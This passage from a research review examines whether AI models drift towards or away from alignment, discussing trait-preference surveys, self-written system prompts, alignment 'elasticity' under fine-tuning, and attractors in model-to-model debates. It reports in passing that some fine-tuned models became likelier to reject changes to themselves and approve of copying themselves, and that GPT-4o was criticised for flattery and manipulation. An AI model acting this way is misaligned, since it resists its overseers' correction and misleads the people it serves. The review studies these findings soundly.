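Here r₁ is the correlation between answers and alignment scores, r₂ between answers and pleasantness, and r₃ between alignment scores and pleasantness. If r₁ is 0.6 and the other two are 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.22.

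| Model | Correlation with alignment scores | After allowing for pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.772 | 0.522 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.756 | 0.520 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.655 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.625 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.625 | 0.199 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.044 | −0.293 |

Every model opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking. Beyond that, the partial correlations were positive for every model from four of the companies and negative for all six of xAI's Grok models. The author concludes that most companies aim for alignment and that models would not reach it by themselves.

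The negative figures for Grok are hard to interpret. The author counted "obedient", "submissive" and "meek" as aligned and "independent" and "autonomous" as misaligned, so a model whose answers favored more autonomy but no harmful traits could also get a negative score. Grok's answers were also inconsistent, with the same model giving both a 1 and a 5 when asked about becoming "more scheming".

A commenter suspected that Grok had been heading for the same friendly outcome as the other models until xAI deliberately trained it not to. The author replied that in that case the pull towards that outcome can't be very strong. The survey can't settle this, because it records where each model ended up, not whether the model would return there after a disturbance. Even if all five companies' models had agreed, that wouldn't have established an attractor, since the companies could all have trained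 for the same answers.

Stated wishes may also have little to do with behaviour. GPT-4o strongly opposed becoming more manipulative, although the post notes that people widely criticised it for flattery and emotional manipulation. Such answers are also easy to change. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), some models fine-tuned on descriptions of what they are became more likely to reject changes to themselves and to approve of copying themselves. A self-description can have this effect without mentioning any preferences or goals.

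The survey proposes a better test, in which developers would try to fine-tune each model towards a trait and check whether models that claim to oppose the change are harder to alter. Nobody has reported doing this for the traits in the survey.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models act on their preferences in a limited way, by writing their own system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Each model started with an empty prompt. It repeatedly drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations and decided whether to keep it, until it declared itself finished or reached a limit. Over 54 experiments, the two Claude models always chose to stop, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs and once continued for 101 rounds. All six models wrote similar values into their prompts, including honesty, clarity and curiosity, and these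 values remained stable even over more than 100 changes.

This is some evidence that the models' stated values don't drift when those models edit their own instructions. But the weights stayed the same, so the same model wrote every version and may have repeated itself. An empty prompt also has no faults to fix, so starting each model with slightly bad instructions would more directly test whether it moves towards better ones.

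### Drifting back to pretraining

There is more direct evidence that models tend to move back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) called this tendency elasticity and tested it in two ways in *Language Models Resist Alignment*.

They first fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones. Going backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For one model, the loss was 0.167 from the third checkpoint back to the first, and 0.235 in the other direction. But some of the gaps were tiny, and the two directions used different target answers. If the earlier checkpoints' answers were more predictable, the loss would be lower even without any pull towards pretraining.

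In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more good training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed. The higher starting scores could explain the faster fall, but not why these models ended up with worse scores than those with less good training. The initial fall was steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining.

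To explain this, they analyse an idealised model that has to compress several datasets at once. When new data disturb the model, the effect on each older dataset is roughly

size of dataset × loss of fit to it ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data should worsen about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Two springs joined end to end behave similarly, since the same force stretches the weaker one further. The analysis assumes the model learns the datasets together, whereas real models learn them one after another. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested elasticity over the whole of pretraining and alignment.

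These models moved only when they were trained further. The same pattern appeared when the good behaviour was only writing positive film reviews, so it isn't specific to values. Fine-tuning doesn't always favour misalignment either. Askin and colleagues found that training on aligned answers could reverse broad misalignment almost completely. Still, elasticity is evidence against the idea that partial alignment naturally deepens, because a small amount of opposing data undid the alignment in these experiments.

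A pull towards pretrained behaviour could help if that behaviour were already good. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

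Tice and colleagues show that pretraining text can change where a model starts and that some of the change lasts. A model can keep a trait without moving further towards it, so their results show persistence but not attraction. If elasticity also applies, a model pretrained on better examples might drift back to better behaviour after harmful fine-tuning. This is a conjecture, since the two groups studied different models and measured different things.

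### Attractors in conversation

Researchers also use "attractor" for a pattern that conversations between models settle into. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such patterns in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They had each model debate a copy of itself and also paired different models. They converted each response into a list of 384 numbers and tracked how the numbers changed during the debate. Copies of the same model tended to end in a region characteristic of that model, and repeating some debates with three random seeds led to similar regions. The seeds affected only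 the conversation, not how the models were trained.

One of Ko and Geiping's measures is weaker evidence than it appears that each model has its own region. It divides the average squared distance from a model's end points to those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own end points. They treat a score above 1 as evidence that the regions are separate, but almost any two sets of end points would score above 1. If two models each had end points at 0 and 2, their regions would be identical and the score would be 2. Four of the models scored below 2. The repeated debates are better evidence for separate regions.

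When different models debated, their end points were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku tends to do.

Gemini, GPT and Qwen models often became more neutral in their opinions, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. Some GPT models that began by opposing a proposal came to support it, so a model's stated position can depend on its partner.

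These debates did not change any model's weights, so a model that adopted its partner's style will not carry that style into its next conversation unless developers train it on the transcript.
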